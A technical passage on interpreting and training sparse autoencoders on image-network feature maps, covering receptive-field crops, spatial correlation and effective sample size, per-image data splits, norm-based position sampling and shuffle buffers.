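Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the images that activate it, often cropped around the position where it is active. A crop that is too small cuts off part of the pattern, while one that is too large includes objects that had no effect on the latent and that a person may mistake for its meaning.

The effective field is the better default for the crop, with the theoretical field as an outer limit. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) used measured receptive fields to show the patches for individual channels. The theoretical widths in five successive layers were 19, 67, 99, 131 and 195 pixels, and the measured fields were much smaller, especially in the later layers. For the last pooling layer of the classifier VGG16, *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) reports a measured width of about 104 pixels and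 a theoretical width of 196, so a crop of the theoretical size would have about 3.5 times the area of one based on the measured size.

None of these measurements covers mixed3b. The rough estimate above suggests starting there with a crop about 67 pixels wide. If the crops for a latent have nothing obvious in common, one can widen them to 91 pixels. Wider crops cannot help, because nothing outside that window affects the vector. The theoretical field sets no such limit at mixed5b.

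The crop also has to be centred correctly. If every layer pads its input by half a kernel on each side, the windows at mixed3b are centred at pixels 0, 8, 16 and so on. The window for row 10 and column 5 is centred at pixel row 80 and column 40. It is 91 pixels wide and extends from pixel rows 35 to 125 and columns −5 to 85, so five of its columns are padding. Some implementations pad unevenly, which moves the centres by a few pixels.

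One crop size may not suit every latent. A latent that relies mainly on the 1×1 branch depends mostly on the inner 59 pixels, and the effective field can also vary with the image. Weak activations may have different causes from strong ones, so Gorton drew example images from ten activation ranges instead of showing only the strongest. The most precise way to find which pixels influence a latent at one position is to compute the gradient, or another measure of influence, from that latent back to the image's pixels.

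### Latents driven by distant parts of the image

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, find that some sparse autoencoder latents in a vision transformer are active far from the image patches that activate them. A vision transformer keeps one vector per patch, and because of attention these vectors are not limited to a local window, even in the early layers.

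They used CLIP ViT-L/14, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and trained an SAE for each layer on 500 million patch vectors from ImageNet. To explain a latent, they took its activation at one patch and used AttnLRP to trace it back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer to the input. AttnLRP divides the activation among the inputs of each layer according to their contribution, with special rules for attention. The resulting map of scores is the latent's effective receptive field in that image.

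For example, Han and colleagues named one latent "Despair" and report that it activates only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Its strongest activation was on a patch of background floor, so a crop around that position would have shown floor. The traced scores pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

To test the maps, they started from a blank image, inserted patches of the original in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the latent's activation returned. Across layers, ordering patches by their traced scores restored the activation considerably faster than ordering them by the latent's activation at each patch. The gain was modest for latents that are active where their pattern occurs. AttnLRP also did better than three other tracing methods, including plain gradients. The test shows that the selected patches can activate the latent on a blank background,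 which is an unusual input for the network, but not that the latent needs those patches in the complete image.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents of each layer by hand and counted those whose strongest patches did not match the traced region. They found few before layer 9, and all of these were active only at the class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch. The share rose to about 14% at layer 22, though with 100 latents, sampling error alone means the true share could be about 8% to 22%. They also acknowledge that the judgements are subjective.

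The percentages do not apply to convolutional layers. At mixed3b, only pixels within 45 pixels of the window's centre along either axis can affect a latent. That is less than six grid steps, so a case like the spilled pills could occur only over a short distance. At mixed5b, it could occur anywhere in the image. Such cases would probably still be rarer than in a transformer, because influence in a network with small kernels is concentrated around the position, as the comparison of ResNet-101 with DeiT-B suggests. InceptionV1 also has no class token. But Han and colleagues did not test convolutional networks, so this is a guess.

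The distinction between where a latent is active and what activates it also applies to convolutional networks. One can trace a latent back to the pixels in any network that allows a backward pass, although a purely convolutional network does not need AttnLRP's rules for attention. In diffusion U-Nets, whose blocks also use attention, a heat map of a latent's activations may highlight a region that did not cause them.

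## Correlation between positions and the effective sample size

The 784 channel vectors that mixed3b produces for one image resemble each other, so they provide less information than 784 independent vectors would. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They measure how similar the members of a group are and use this to convert the number of interviews into an effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise estimate.

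### Shared pixels and smooth images

Positions resemble each other partly because their windows share pixels, and partly because even separate pixels in a natural image tend to be similar.

To isolate the effect of shared pixels, suppose that the pixels are independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$. In one dimension, a kernel with three weights produces the neighbouring outputs

$$y_1 = w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3, \qquad y_2 = w_1x_2+w_2x_3+w_3x_4,$$

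and their covariance is $\sigma^2(w_1w_2+w_2w_3)$. If the three weights are equal, the correlation is 2/3 between neighbours, 1/3 at two steps and zero from three steps onwards. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) uses a covariance of this kind to explain why neighbouring outputs correlate even when the pixels don't. In its tests on randomly initialised networks, five layers correlated neighbours more strongly than one.

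Outputs that share pixels need not be similar, though. The edge-detecting kernel (−1, 0, 1) gives a correlation of zero between neighbours and −1/2 between positions two steps apart. The overlap limits the distance over which shared pixels can correlate outputs, and the weights determine the strength and sign of that correlation.

Correlation from the smoothness of images is not limited to overlapping windows. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes an explanation from Ruderman's work on natural image statistics. If pixels correlate about equally within an object and not at all between objects, the correlation at a given distance follows the probability that two pixels that far apart belong to the same object. Two windows that share no pixels can therefore produce similar channel vectors if, for example, both show the same lawn.

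A layer can also remove some of the correlation in its input. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) sums the spatial autocorrelation over all channels. This sum is zero at every nonzero distance if the filters' combined power at each spatial frequency is inversely proportional to the images' power at that frequency. But the derivation covers linear filters without a ReLU, and individual channels can still be correlated across positions if their positive and negative autocorrelations cancel in the sum.

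### Measuring correlation by grid distance

Let $q_p$ be the quantity of interest at position $p$, such as the activation of one channel or one latent. With its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over all images and positions, the correlation at displacement $\delta$ is

$$\rho(\delta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(q_p-\mu)(q_{p+\delta}-\mu)\big]}{\sigma^2},$$

where the expectation runs over images and over all positions $p$ for which $p+\delta$ is still on the grid. Plotting $\rho(\delta)$ against the length of $\delta$ shows how quickly the correlation fades. To get a single curve for the entire channel vector, one can sum the covariances and the variances over channels before dividing.

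The mean $\mu$ has to come from the whole dataset, because subtracting each image's own mean would remove what its positions have in common and make the correlation too low. The intra-image correlation $\rho$ is the average of $\rho(\delta)$ over all pairs of different positions.

### Published evidence on feature maps

Much of the evidence comes from work on dropout, which reduces overfitting by setting randomly chosen activations to zero during training. *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks* (2014) found that ordinary dropout on feature maps generally lengthened training without preventing overfitting. The paper attributes this to correlation, since zeroing one activation has little effect if its neighbour has nearly the same value. It proposes SpatialDropout, which zeroes whole channels instead. *DropBlock* (2018) zeroes contiguous squares, which raised the average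 precision of the object detector RetinaNet on the COCO dataset from 36.8% to 38.4%. Both results are consistent with correlated positions, but we cannot calculate $\rho$ from a gain in accuracy.

*Spatial Correlation and Value Prediction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) counts zeros in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. On average, 66% of zero activations lay in all-zero 2×2 windows and 47% in all-zero 3×3 windows. If positions were independent and 70% of activations were zero, these shares would be only 34% and 6%. With independent positions, about 90% of activations would have to be zero to produce the measured shares.

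Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared each activation in AlexNet's second convolutional layer with eight others from the same channel, about four grid steps away. The filters at these positions overlapped by less than 20%, yet the squares of the activations were correlated, with a strength that varied by channel and, for some channels, by direction. Smoothness alone does not explain this dependence, because the activations also share some input. AlexNet's kernel sizes and strides give each one a window 51 pixels wide, and windows four steps apart share 19 pixels of that width. A low correlation between two activations doesn't prove they are independent, because their squares can still correlate if both activations tend to be large in magnitude in textured regions.

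Published results disagree on whether correlation grows with depth. *Spatial Correlation and Value Prediction* found more all-zero windows in deeper layers. Rotman and Wolf (2021), in *Natural Statistics of Network Activations and Implications for Knowledge Distillation*, also found stronger correlation with depth. They computed the power spectra of three feature maps of a WideResNet, an image classifier, on small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset. The slope of each spectrum on logarithmic axes gave an exponent $\alpha$. If power is proportional to spatial frequency raised to the power $\alpha$, the correlation at distance $r$ has the form

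$$C(r) = C_1 + C_2\, r^{-(2+\alpha)}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was −0.69 for the earliest map and −1.57 for the middle one. By this formula, doubling the distance between two positions leaves 40% of the distance-dependent part of their correlation in the earliest map and 74% in the middle one. For the last map $\alpha$ was −3.26, which they interpret as highly non-local structure. An untrained copy of the network had nearly flat spectra, a sign of little correlation, so training must have created much of the correlation in the trained network. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* found correlated outputs in random networks, which is hard to reconcile with this result, although the networks and inputs differed.

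Two other studies found the opposite trend. Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz report that activations in AlexNet's third layer were on average much less dependent across space than those in the second. Chen, Gautier and Aydore (2020), in *DropCluster*, computed a statistic that compares how much an activation differs from its neighbours with how much it differs from randomly chosen positions, where 0.5 means no spatial structure. In the first layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny ImageNet, most channels had values close to 1, but in deeper layers the values moved towards 0.5. Some first-layer channels had values close to 0, which Chen and colleagues classify as unstructured, although by their formula 0 would mean that an activation differs more from its neighbours than from random positions.

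The studies may disagree because they measured different things. All-zero windows become more common when a layer has more zeros, and one grid step covers more pixels in deeper layers. None of these results gives $\rho$ for mixed3b, so the values 0.1 and 0.3 in the calculations below are only illustrative.

### The design effect

Take $m$ positions of one image. (Earlier formulas used $m$ for the number of latents.) Suppose that the quantity has variance $\sigma^2$ at each position and that every pair of positions has the same correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average over these positions is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, divided by $m^2$:

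$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar q) = \frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

For independent positions it would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing $m$ by it gives the effective sample size:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

*Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on language-model reasoning, uses the same formula and credits it to survey sampling. As $m$ grows, $m_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$ from below. At $\rho=0.1$, the design effect of 784 positions is $1 + 783\cdot 0.1 = 79.3$, so they are equivalent to 784/79.3 = 9.9 independent positions.

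| $\rho$ (illustrative) | 10 random positions | All 784 positions | Ceiling $1/\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 88.8 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the images are independent, their effective sample sizes add up. At $\rho=0.1$, the 1.0 billion channel vectors from ImageNet have an effective sample size of about 12.7 million. Ten random positions per image give 12.8 million vectors, with an effective sample size of about 6.7 million. Using every position instead of ten therefore gives about 78 times as many vectors but less than doubles the effective sample size.

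The variance formula also offers a quick way to estimate $\rho$. Compute the average of the quantity for each image, and let $V$ be the variance of these averages. Then

$$\rho = \frac{mV/\sigma^2 - 1}{m-1}.$$

With 784 positions, $\rho$ is 0.1 if the variance of the image averages is about 10.1% of the variance of the individual values. Estimating $\rho$ this way requires one pass over the feature maps and no comparison of pairs.

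### Correlation that fades with distance

Equal correlation is unrealistic on a grid, where adjacent positions are more alike than opposite corners. For the full grid, the formula is still exact if $\rho$ is the average correlation over all pairs, because the variance depends only on the sum of all covariances. It also holds on average for positions drawn uniformly at random. For any other selection, the variance depends on how the positions are arranged.

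Suppose the correlation between two positions is $0.8^d$, where $d$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. On a 28×28 grid, the average correlation $\rho$ is then 0.072, and all 784 positions are equivalent to 13.7 independent ones. Nine positions spaced 12 steps apart are equivalent to 7.5 independent ones, more than half the figure for the whole grid, while nine in a 3×3 block are equivalent to only 1.4.

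The effective sample size cannot exceed $1/\rho$ when all positions are equally correlated, but it can keep growing with image size when correlation fades with distance. A larger image adds distant positions that are almost independent of the rest, which lowers the average $\rho$. A 56×56 grid with the same correlation per step is equivalent to 46 independent positions. A finer grid over the same image would not give this increase, because its additional positions lie between existing ones.

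### Evidence from batch normalisation

Batch normalisation in convolutional networks estimates each channel's mean and variance from all images and positions in a training batch. It therefore relies on the same kind of correlated samples as an SAE trained on individual positions.

Shekhovtsov and Flach (2018), in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning*, tested how quickly the noise in these estimates shrinks as the number of images or positions grows. If all activations were independent, the variance of the noise would be inversely proportional to both numbers. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, this clearly held for images in all layers. It held only approximately for positions, with the largest deviation in the input layer. They attribute the deviations to spatial correlation.

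Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effective sample size. They measured the ratio of a channel's true standard deviation to its estimate from one batch of 32 images. For $n$ independent normal samples, this ratio has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{2n}$. The measured standard deviation of the ratio was 0.05 in the first layer, which corresponds to 200 independent samples per batch, or about 6 per image. In the fifth layer it was 0.02, which corresponds to about 39 per image. If the activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the true sample sizes are higher. These sample sizes apply to estimating a variance and could be different for a mean.

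Another experiment compared ways to spread a fixed number of values over images. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Batch Normalization Sampling*, trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with batches of 128 images but computed the normalisation statistics from only 3.1% of the values. The validation error was 30.4% when they used a small patch from every image, close to the 29.8% of ordinary batch normalisation. It was 31.7% when they used four randomly selected whole images, and 35.2% when they took the whole images from the same four batch slots every time.

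The design effect predicts this order. On a 56×56 feature map, each patch has 98 positions. At $\rho=0.1$, the 128 patches are equivalent to about 1,170 independent values and the four whole images to only 40. Positions within a patch are close together, so their correlation is probably higher, but even at 0.5 the patches are equivalent to about 250. The formula doesn't explain the result for completely random points. Their values should be less correlated than those in patches, but training on them was less stable and accuracy was much lower. Chen and colleagues suspect that such a sample occasionally consists of unrepresentative points. Their experiment therefore supports spreading samples over many images more clearly than it supports the formula in detail.

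### Rare features

Each latent in an SAE has its own $\rho$, so a single value cannot describe the whole SAE. A latent for blue sky is active over large regions and has a high $\rho$, while one for small bright dots may have a $\rho$ near zero.

For rare features, the number of distinct images matters most. A latent that is active in one image out of 1,000, and at 50 positions in each of those images, is active in 1,280 ImageNet images and at 64,000 positions. If the latent is either on or off, its $\rho$ is about 0.063 and the design effect of the full grid is 50. Dividing 64,000 by 50 gives 1,280, the number of images.

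Now suppose the latent is active at only one position in each of those images. Its $\rho$ is nearly zero, so the formula counts all 784 positions fully, but the SAE still has only 1,280 examples from which to learn the feature. An effective sample size of 784 per image means that the latent's average activation can be estimated precisely for a table of this size, not that the table contains many examples of the feature.

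Sampling more positions per image does make it easier to catch a rare feature at all. Ten random positions per image would capture the 50-position feature in roughly half of the 1,280 images that contain it, but the single-position feature in only about 16. Using the full grid adds little for large features, but for small ones it can increase the number of examples almost in proportion to the number of positions.

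### A claim about effective training samples

In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the bottleneck of diffusion models, then matched its latents to attributes such as "smiling" or "young". Each training batch contained 64 images, and they treated all $N=HW$ positions of each feature map as separate samples. They write that this lets them "substantially increase the number of effective training samples".

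Using every spatial position as a training sample probably increases the effective sample size compared with using one vector per image, but by less than a factor of $N$, the number of positions per image. For an 8×8 bottleneck, $N=64$, so a batch of 64 images would have 4,096 vectors. If the correlation $\rho$ between positions in the same image is 0.1, these are equivalent to about 560 independent vectors, which is 8.8 times as many as with one vector per image. At $\rho=0.3$, they are equivalent to about 210, or 3.2 times as many.

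The actual gain depends on the latent. Age affects skin and hair across much of a face, so a latent for "young" could be active at many positions at once. If the bottleneck contains attention, each vector can also include information from the whole image, which may raise $\rho$ further. For a latent that responds to a small detail, the gain could be much closer to 64. Measuring $\rho$ for the trained latents would show the gain for each one, which the number of vectors alone cannot, and would take little time compared with the six hours that He and colleagues report for training the SAE.

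### What shuffling changes

The design effect shows how much shuffling reduces the noise in a batch's gradient. If the gradients at positions in the same image have a correlation of 0.1, an unshuffled batch of 4,096 vectors from mixed3b, which covers about 5.2 images, gives an average gradient as noisy as one from about 52 independent vectors. A batch shuffled across the whole of ImageNet contains on average only six or seven pairs of vectors from the same image, out of 8.4 million pairs, so it is almost equivalent to 4,096 independent vectors. Shuffling therefore reduces the variance of the average gradient by a factor of about 79.

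Shuffling adds no information to the table, however. It moves correlated vectors from the same batch to different batches, but a complete pass still covers the same images. Repeated passes don't add information either, though they can bring the SAE closer to the best fit for the table. Gorton trained on shuffled vectors for about 500 passes and 5 billion vectors in total. With ten positions per image, the underlying table has only about 12.8 million rows, which gives an effective sample size of 6.7 million at $\rho=0.1$.

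Correlation between columns is a separate problem, which shuffling the rows doesn't affect. *Network Deconvolution* (Ye, Evanusa and colleagues, 2019) studies tables in which each row is an image patch and each column is a pixel in that patch. Neighbouring columns are shifted copies of almost the same data, so they are heavily correlated, which slows gradient descent. In linear regression, gradient descent could reach the solution in one step if the columns were uncorrelated and had equal variance.

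The columns of a flattened SAE's table are channels, so correlation between positions appears only among the rows. If each sample were a 3×3 block of positions, this correlation would also appear among the columns. Ye and colleagues also use the redundancy between rows, subsampling positions by a factor of 3 to 5 when they compute the covariance between columns. This makes the step 10 to 20 times faster.

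### Sample bounds for dictionary learning

Theoretical guarantees for dictionary learning usually assume that the samples are independent draws from one distribution. They typically bound the difference between the average reconstruction error on the training samples and the expected error on new ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound scales as the square root of the ratio of the number of dictionary entries to the number of samples $n$.

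An SAE for mixed3b with 3,840 atoms of 480 numbers each has about 1.84 million dictionary entries. Setting $n$ to the 1.0 billion channel vectors gives $\sqrt{1.84/1000} \approx 0.04$, but the bound doesn't apply because the vectors are dependent. Setting $n$ to the 1.28 million images gives 1.2, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible error is 1.

The calculation with images is valid if the images are independent, because the average error over an image's positions can be treated as a single observation, regardless of the correlation within the image. For a fixed dictionary, Bernstein's inequality gives a sharper bound by using the variance of these image averages, which is $\sigma^2[1+(m-1)\rho]/m$, where $\sigma^2$ and $\rho$ here refer to the reconstruction error at single positions. The main term of the bound is the same as for $N \cdot m_{\text{eff}}$ independent vectors,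 where $N$ is the number of images, but a smaller term still depends on $N$ alone.

When correlation fades with distance in long sequences or large grids, proofs often divide the data into blocks that are far enough apart to be nearly independent. The number of blocks then replaces the number of samples. With feature maps, the images already provide these blocks. These results concern reconstruction error, and a small gap between training and test error does not guarantee that the SAE has found the right atoms.

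### Splitting and resampling by image

When an SAE is tested on held-out data, whole images should be assigned to either the training or the test set. If the test set is instead a random 10% of all vectors, the chance that all eight neighbours of a test vector from the interior of the grid are also in the test set is one in 100 million. Almost every test vector then has a similar neighbour in the training set, so an SAE that has memorised individual images still appears to generalise. Near-duplicate photographs should also be kept on the same side of the split, as should all denoising steps of an image generated by a diffusion model.

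The same rule applies to error bars. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new datasets from the test data with replacement and recalculating the result for each. If it draws individual positions, it treats them as independent. With all 784 positions and $\rho=0.1$, the confidence interval it gives for a mean should be $\sqrt{79.3} \approx 8.9$ times wider, and at $\rho=0.3$ about 15 times. Drawing whole images with all their positions corrects this without an estimate of $\rho$. To compare two SAEs, one can resample the per-image differences in their errors, which removes the variation in difficulty between images that affects both SAEs alike.

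### Reconstruction errors in the next convolution

Correlation between positions also matters after training, when someone replaces a feature map with its reconstruction and runs the rest of the network. The next convolution with a window larger than 1×1 combines the errors of neighbouring positions. If these errors point in the same direction, they can add up.

In the earlier two-channel example, an L1 penalty shrank the reconstruction of (3, 4) to (2.7, 3.6), leaving an error of (0.3, 0.4) with length 0.5. If nine neighbouring positions all contain (3, 4), as they might on a uniform texture, their errors are identical and add up to (2.7, 3.6), which has length 4.5. Nine errors of the same length in random directions would typically have a sum of length about 1.5. A missing atom has a similar effect, because the SAE leaves out the same component wherever the pattern occurs.

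For a single channel, let the errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$ and an equal correlation $\rho_e$ between all positions in the window. A kernel with weights $w_u$ turns them into an output error with variance

$$\sigma_e^2\Big[(1-\rho_e)\sum_u w_u^2 + \rho_e\Big(\sum_u w_u\Big)^2\Big].$$

If all nine weights of a 3×3 kernel are equal, the variance is $1+8\rho_e$ times as large as with independent errors, or five times as large at $\rho_e=0.5$. This factor is the design effect for nine positions. If the weights sum to zero, as in many edge detectors, the shared part of the error cancels, and at $\rho_e=0.5$ the variance is half as large as with independent errors. Errors therefore accumulate mainly in channels that sum evidence over a region, and two SAEs with the same mean squared error can affect the next layer's output to different degrees.

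One can test for this by running the network with the actual reconstruction and then with a control in which each position receives an error vector from a random position in another image. The control's errors have the same sizes overall but are no longer aligned between neighbours. If the actual reconstruction changes the network's output more than the control does, aligned errors are a likely cause. The comparison doesn't isolate alignment completely, because the control also separates each error from the channel vector that produced it.

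## Choosing which positions to train on

A full table of channel vectors is large and repetitive, so researchers often train on a few positions per image. The choice of positions matters because an SAE can only learn atoms for patterns that appear in its training sample.

### Published recipes

The simplest method, which predates SAEs for vision, is to take one random position from each image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) used it to collect InceptionV1 channel vectors from one million ImageNet images, avoiding the edges of the grid because of boundary effects. The paper then placed similar vectors close together to map the patterns that the network typically represents. A sample of 100,000 vectors was often enough for such an atlas, but an SAE with thousands of atoms needs far more.

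In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) reused this sampler on the first two layers of InceptionV1 and left out a border one position wide. They chose positions at random because always taking the centre would favour whatever usually appears in the middle of a photograph. At mixed3b, the same border would remove 108 of the 784 positions, but 495 have windows that reach into the padding.

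The two SAE studies of InceptionV1 took ten positions per image and favoured those with a large norm $\lVert x\rVert$, the length of the channel vector. Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to activation magnitude, while Bozoukov took the ten with the highest norm. Both wanted to save compute, since most positions show background and produce small activations. Ten positions are 1.3% of the grid at mixed3b and about 5% of the 14×14 grids in the mixed4 layers that Bozoukov studied.

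Gorton trained on 5 billion vectors, which is about 390 passes over a table of 12.8 million, but the paper reports "approximately 500 epochs". A count of 500 would fit a table of 10 million vectors, the number one million images would supply. Gorton doesn't explain the difference or say whether the positions were redrawn between passes. Bozoukov trained each SAE on about a billion vectors, or roughly 78 passes. An image's ten strongest positions are the same on every pass, so repeated passes add no new vectors.

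Gorton's 5 billion training samples would have been enough to go through all 1.0 billion channel vectors of mixed3b five times. Keeping ten positions per image therefore reduced storage but not the number of training samples. The compute saving Gorton had in mind comes from drawing more of those samples from strong positions.

### How sampling by norm changes the loss

Let $\ell(x_p)$ be the SAE's loss at position $p$ of an image with $P$ positions, and let $\bar n$ be the average norm in that image. Uniform sampling minimises the plain average of $\ell$. Norm-proportional sampling picks position $p$ with probability $q_p = \lVert x_p\rVert/(P\bar n)$, so the expected loss becomes

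$$\sum_p q_p\,\ell(x_p) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{\lVert x_p\rVert}{\bar n}\,\ell(x_p).$$

Each position now counts in proportion to its norm. Multiplying the loss of each sampled vector by

$$w_p = \frac{\bar n}{\lVert x_p\rVert}$$

cancels this factor and restores the uniform average. The average $\bar n$ has to come from the same image, because Gorton drew the same number of positions from every image. A weight of $1/\lVert x_p\rVert$ alone would restore the balance within each image but give images with a low average norm more influence. Gorton mentions no weights, so strong positions presumably kept their extra influence on the loss.

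Suppose that 90% of positions have norm 1 and 10% have norm 10. Norm-proportional sampling raises the share of norm-10 positions in the sample from 10% to 53%. If the SAE's error is the same fraction of every vector's norm, a norm-10 vector has a hundred times the squared error of a norm-1 vector. The norm-10 positions then account for 92% of the squared error under uniform sampling and 99% under norm-proportional sampling.

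| Training setup | Strong positions' share of samples | Their share of squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 92% |
| Norm-proportional | 53% | 99% |
| Norm-proportional with weights | 53% | 92% |
| Uniform, vectors scaled to length 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Norm-proportional, vectors scaled to length 1 | 53% | 53% |

The weighted version is standard importance sampling, which draws influential samples more often and corrects for this with weights. The gradient for the SAE's weight matrices grows roughly with the square of the norm, because it multiplies the error by an activation or an input value. In the example, uniform sampling gives a mean squared gradient size of 0.9·1² + 0.1·100² = 1,001 per sample. Norm-proportional sampling with weights reduces this to about 192, so roughly a fifth as many samples give an equally precise gradient. The weighted version therefore uses less compute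 on backgrounds without changing the loss.

Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the norm's influence on the squared error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) does this for language models, after subtracting from each vector the mean of its entries. On feature maps, uniform sampling would then leave 90% of the squared error at the weak positions, many of which may contain little more than blank background. Combining unit length with norm-proportional sampling splits the error almost evenly between weak and strong positions in the example, which seems a sensible compromise if both matter.

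The assumption of equal relative error fits a TopK SAE better than one with an L1 penalty. In the earlier example with $\lambda=1$, the penalty lowered an activation from 5 to 4.5. It would also subtract 0.5 from activations of 10 and 1, so the strong vector would lose only 5% of its length and the weak one half. A vector of length 0.5 or less would have no active latent. Gorton's SAEs use an L1 penalty, so faint patterns can be at a disadvantage even when they appear in the sample.

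### Features at weak positions

A position with a small norm may still be interesting. A vector with one channel at 5 and all others at zero has a norm of 5, while a vector with a hundred channels at 1 has a norm of 10. The first may still be the cleaner example of a single feature.

The table gives the approximate number of images in which each sampler selects the feature's position, using the earlier example of a feature that occurs at only one position in each of 1,280 images. Each sampler takes ten positions per image at mixed3b, and the other positions have the norms from the previous example.

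| Sampler | Feature at a strong position | Feature at a weak position | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16 | 16 | Low |
| Norm-proportional | 86 | 9 | Higher if strong positions cluster |
| Top-norm | Up to 1,280 | 0 | Highest if strong positions cluster |
| Spaced | 16 | 16 | Lowest |

The four samplers differ in how useful their vectors are, but they take about the same compute per vector. Each needs the full feature map, because the network computes all positions together, and calculating the norms adds very little.

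Top-norm sampling excludes any feature that occurs only outside the ten strongest positions of an image. Positions are ranked within each image, so a photograph of a plain sky still contributes ten vectors of sky, but a faint texture that always appears alongside a strongly activating object is absent from the training set. Reweighting can't correct this, because those positions have zero probability of being selected. A simple remedy is to draw half of the positions by uniform sampling and half by norm-proportional sampling. Every position then has at least half of its uniform probability, so the correcting weight never exceeds 2.

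Some evidence from language models suggests that changing the training sample changes the dictionary. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an SAE with 34 million latents, few of which were specific to a safety-relevant topic. More such latents appeared after the team added synthetic text on that topic to the training data. Anthropic presents this result as preliminary. It suggests that sampling strong positions more often would give an InceptionV1 SAE finer-grained latents for objects, possibly while representing backgrounds less well, but neither Gorton nor Bozoukov compared sampling methods.

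The choice also affects code maps. A TopK SAE with $k=32$ selects 32 latents at every position of a new image, including the background. If it was trained only on high-norm positions, it reconstructs a patch of wall from atoms learned mainly from objects, and a latent that is active there may mean little. One could train on a mixed sample instead, or leave positions blank in the heat map when their norms fall below the training range.

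### Errors hidden by large norms

A single reconstruction score can hide poor performance at weak positions. In the example, an SAE that reconstructs strong positions perfectly and outputs zero at all others fails at 90% of positions but still accounts for 92% of the total squared length. On a test set sampled in proportion to norm, it would account for 99%.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a related effect in language models, where a few extremely large activations can place almost all of the variance along one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Squared error also gives most of the weight to the largest values in feature maps, although there the imbalance is between positions rather than directions. For feature maps, it would help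 to test on uniformly sampled positions and report the relative error separately for several ranges of norm.

Sampling by norm also transfers poorly to vision transformers. Delisle and Tan cite Darcet and others, who found that these networks reuse some background patches for internal computation and give them unusually high norms. A top-norm sampler would pick those patches, although they may hold little information about the image at their location. InceptionV1 has no attention, so this explanation does not apply to it, but checking where the high norms occur is a sensible first step with any new network.

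### Clustered and spaced positions

Strong positions probably occur in groups, since an object covers many neighbouring cells. Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz found that squared activations correlate several steps apart, which also suggests grouping. But neither SAE study reports how close together its selected positions are, so we don't know how much redundancy top-norm sampling adds.

Counting adjacent pairs would be an easy way to check whether the selected positions are clustered. On a 14×14 grid, ten random positions contain on average 1.7 pairs that touch along a side or at a corner. Ten positions in a 2×5 block contain 21. A count near 2 would mean that clustering is not a problem, while a count near 20 would mean that most of the positions come from a single patch.

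If correlation fades as $0.8^d$ with grid distance $d$, as in the earlier example, ten random positions at mixed3b are equivalent to about 6.1 independent ones, while ten in a 2×5 block are equivalent to only 1.5. Norm-proportional sampling should fall between the two, because it sometimes picks lower-norm positions elsewhere in the image.

Spaced sampling spreads the positions out. One way is to divide the 28×28 grid into 16 blocks of 7×7 and draw one random position from each. Every position has the same 1/49 chance of being drawn, so the loss needs no correction. With the same fading correlation, these 16 positions are equivalent to 9.1 independent ones, compared with 7.7 for 16 positions drawn at random from the whole grid. The gain is modest, but it requires no extra computation. A fixed set of widely spaced positions would be a poor substitute because it would always sample the same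 parts of the photographs.

One can combine spacing with a preference for high-norm positions by drawing a position from each 7×7 block with probability proportional to its norm, then weighting its loss by the block's average norm divided by the position's norm. This still favours objects over blank areas within a block, but no single object can supply every sampled position unless it fills the image.

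### Shuffle buffers

The order of the chosen positions also matters, because a batch of vectors from a few images gives a noisy gradient. Gorton's table of ten positions per image is small enough to shuffle whole in memory. For larger samples, researchers use a shuffle buffer. They run the network on some images, put the resulting vectors in a pool and draw training batches from it at random. When the pool shrinks to a certain size, they refill it by running the network on new images.

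*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) used a buffer of 500 million vectors from a vision encoder and refilled it whenever it was half empty. Training took one pass over ImageNet with batches of 8,192. At mixed3b, a buffer this size would take 480 GB and hold every position of about 640,000 images.

A much smaller buffer provides nearly all of the noise reduction that shuffling gives within a batch. Four million vectors from mixed3b take 3.8 GB and come from about 5,100 images. In a batch of 4,096 drawn from this buffer, each vector shares its image with only 0.8 others on average. At an intra-image correlation of $\rho=0.1$, the batch is equivalent to about 3,800 independent vectors, compared with 52 for the unshuffled batch from five images.

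A small buffer also limits the variety of images the SAE trains on at any one time. Using up half of those four million vectors takes almost 500 batches, all drawn from the same 5,100 images. If the program reads ImageNet class by class, with about 1,280 images in each, the buffer holds only four classes at once. The SAE may then adapt to dogs for a while and lose some of what it learned about boats. Shuffling the list of image files before running the network prevents this and requires almost no memory.

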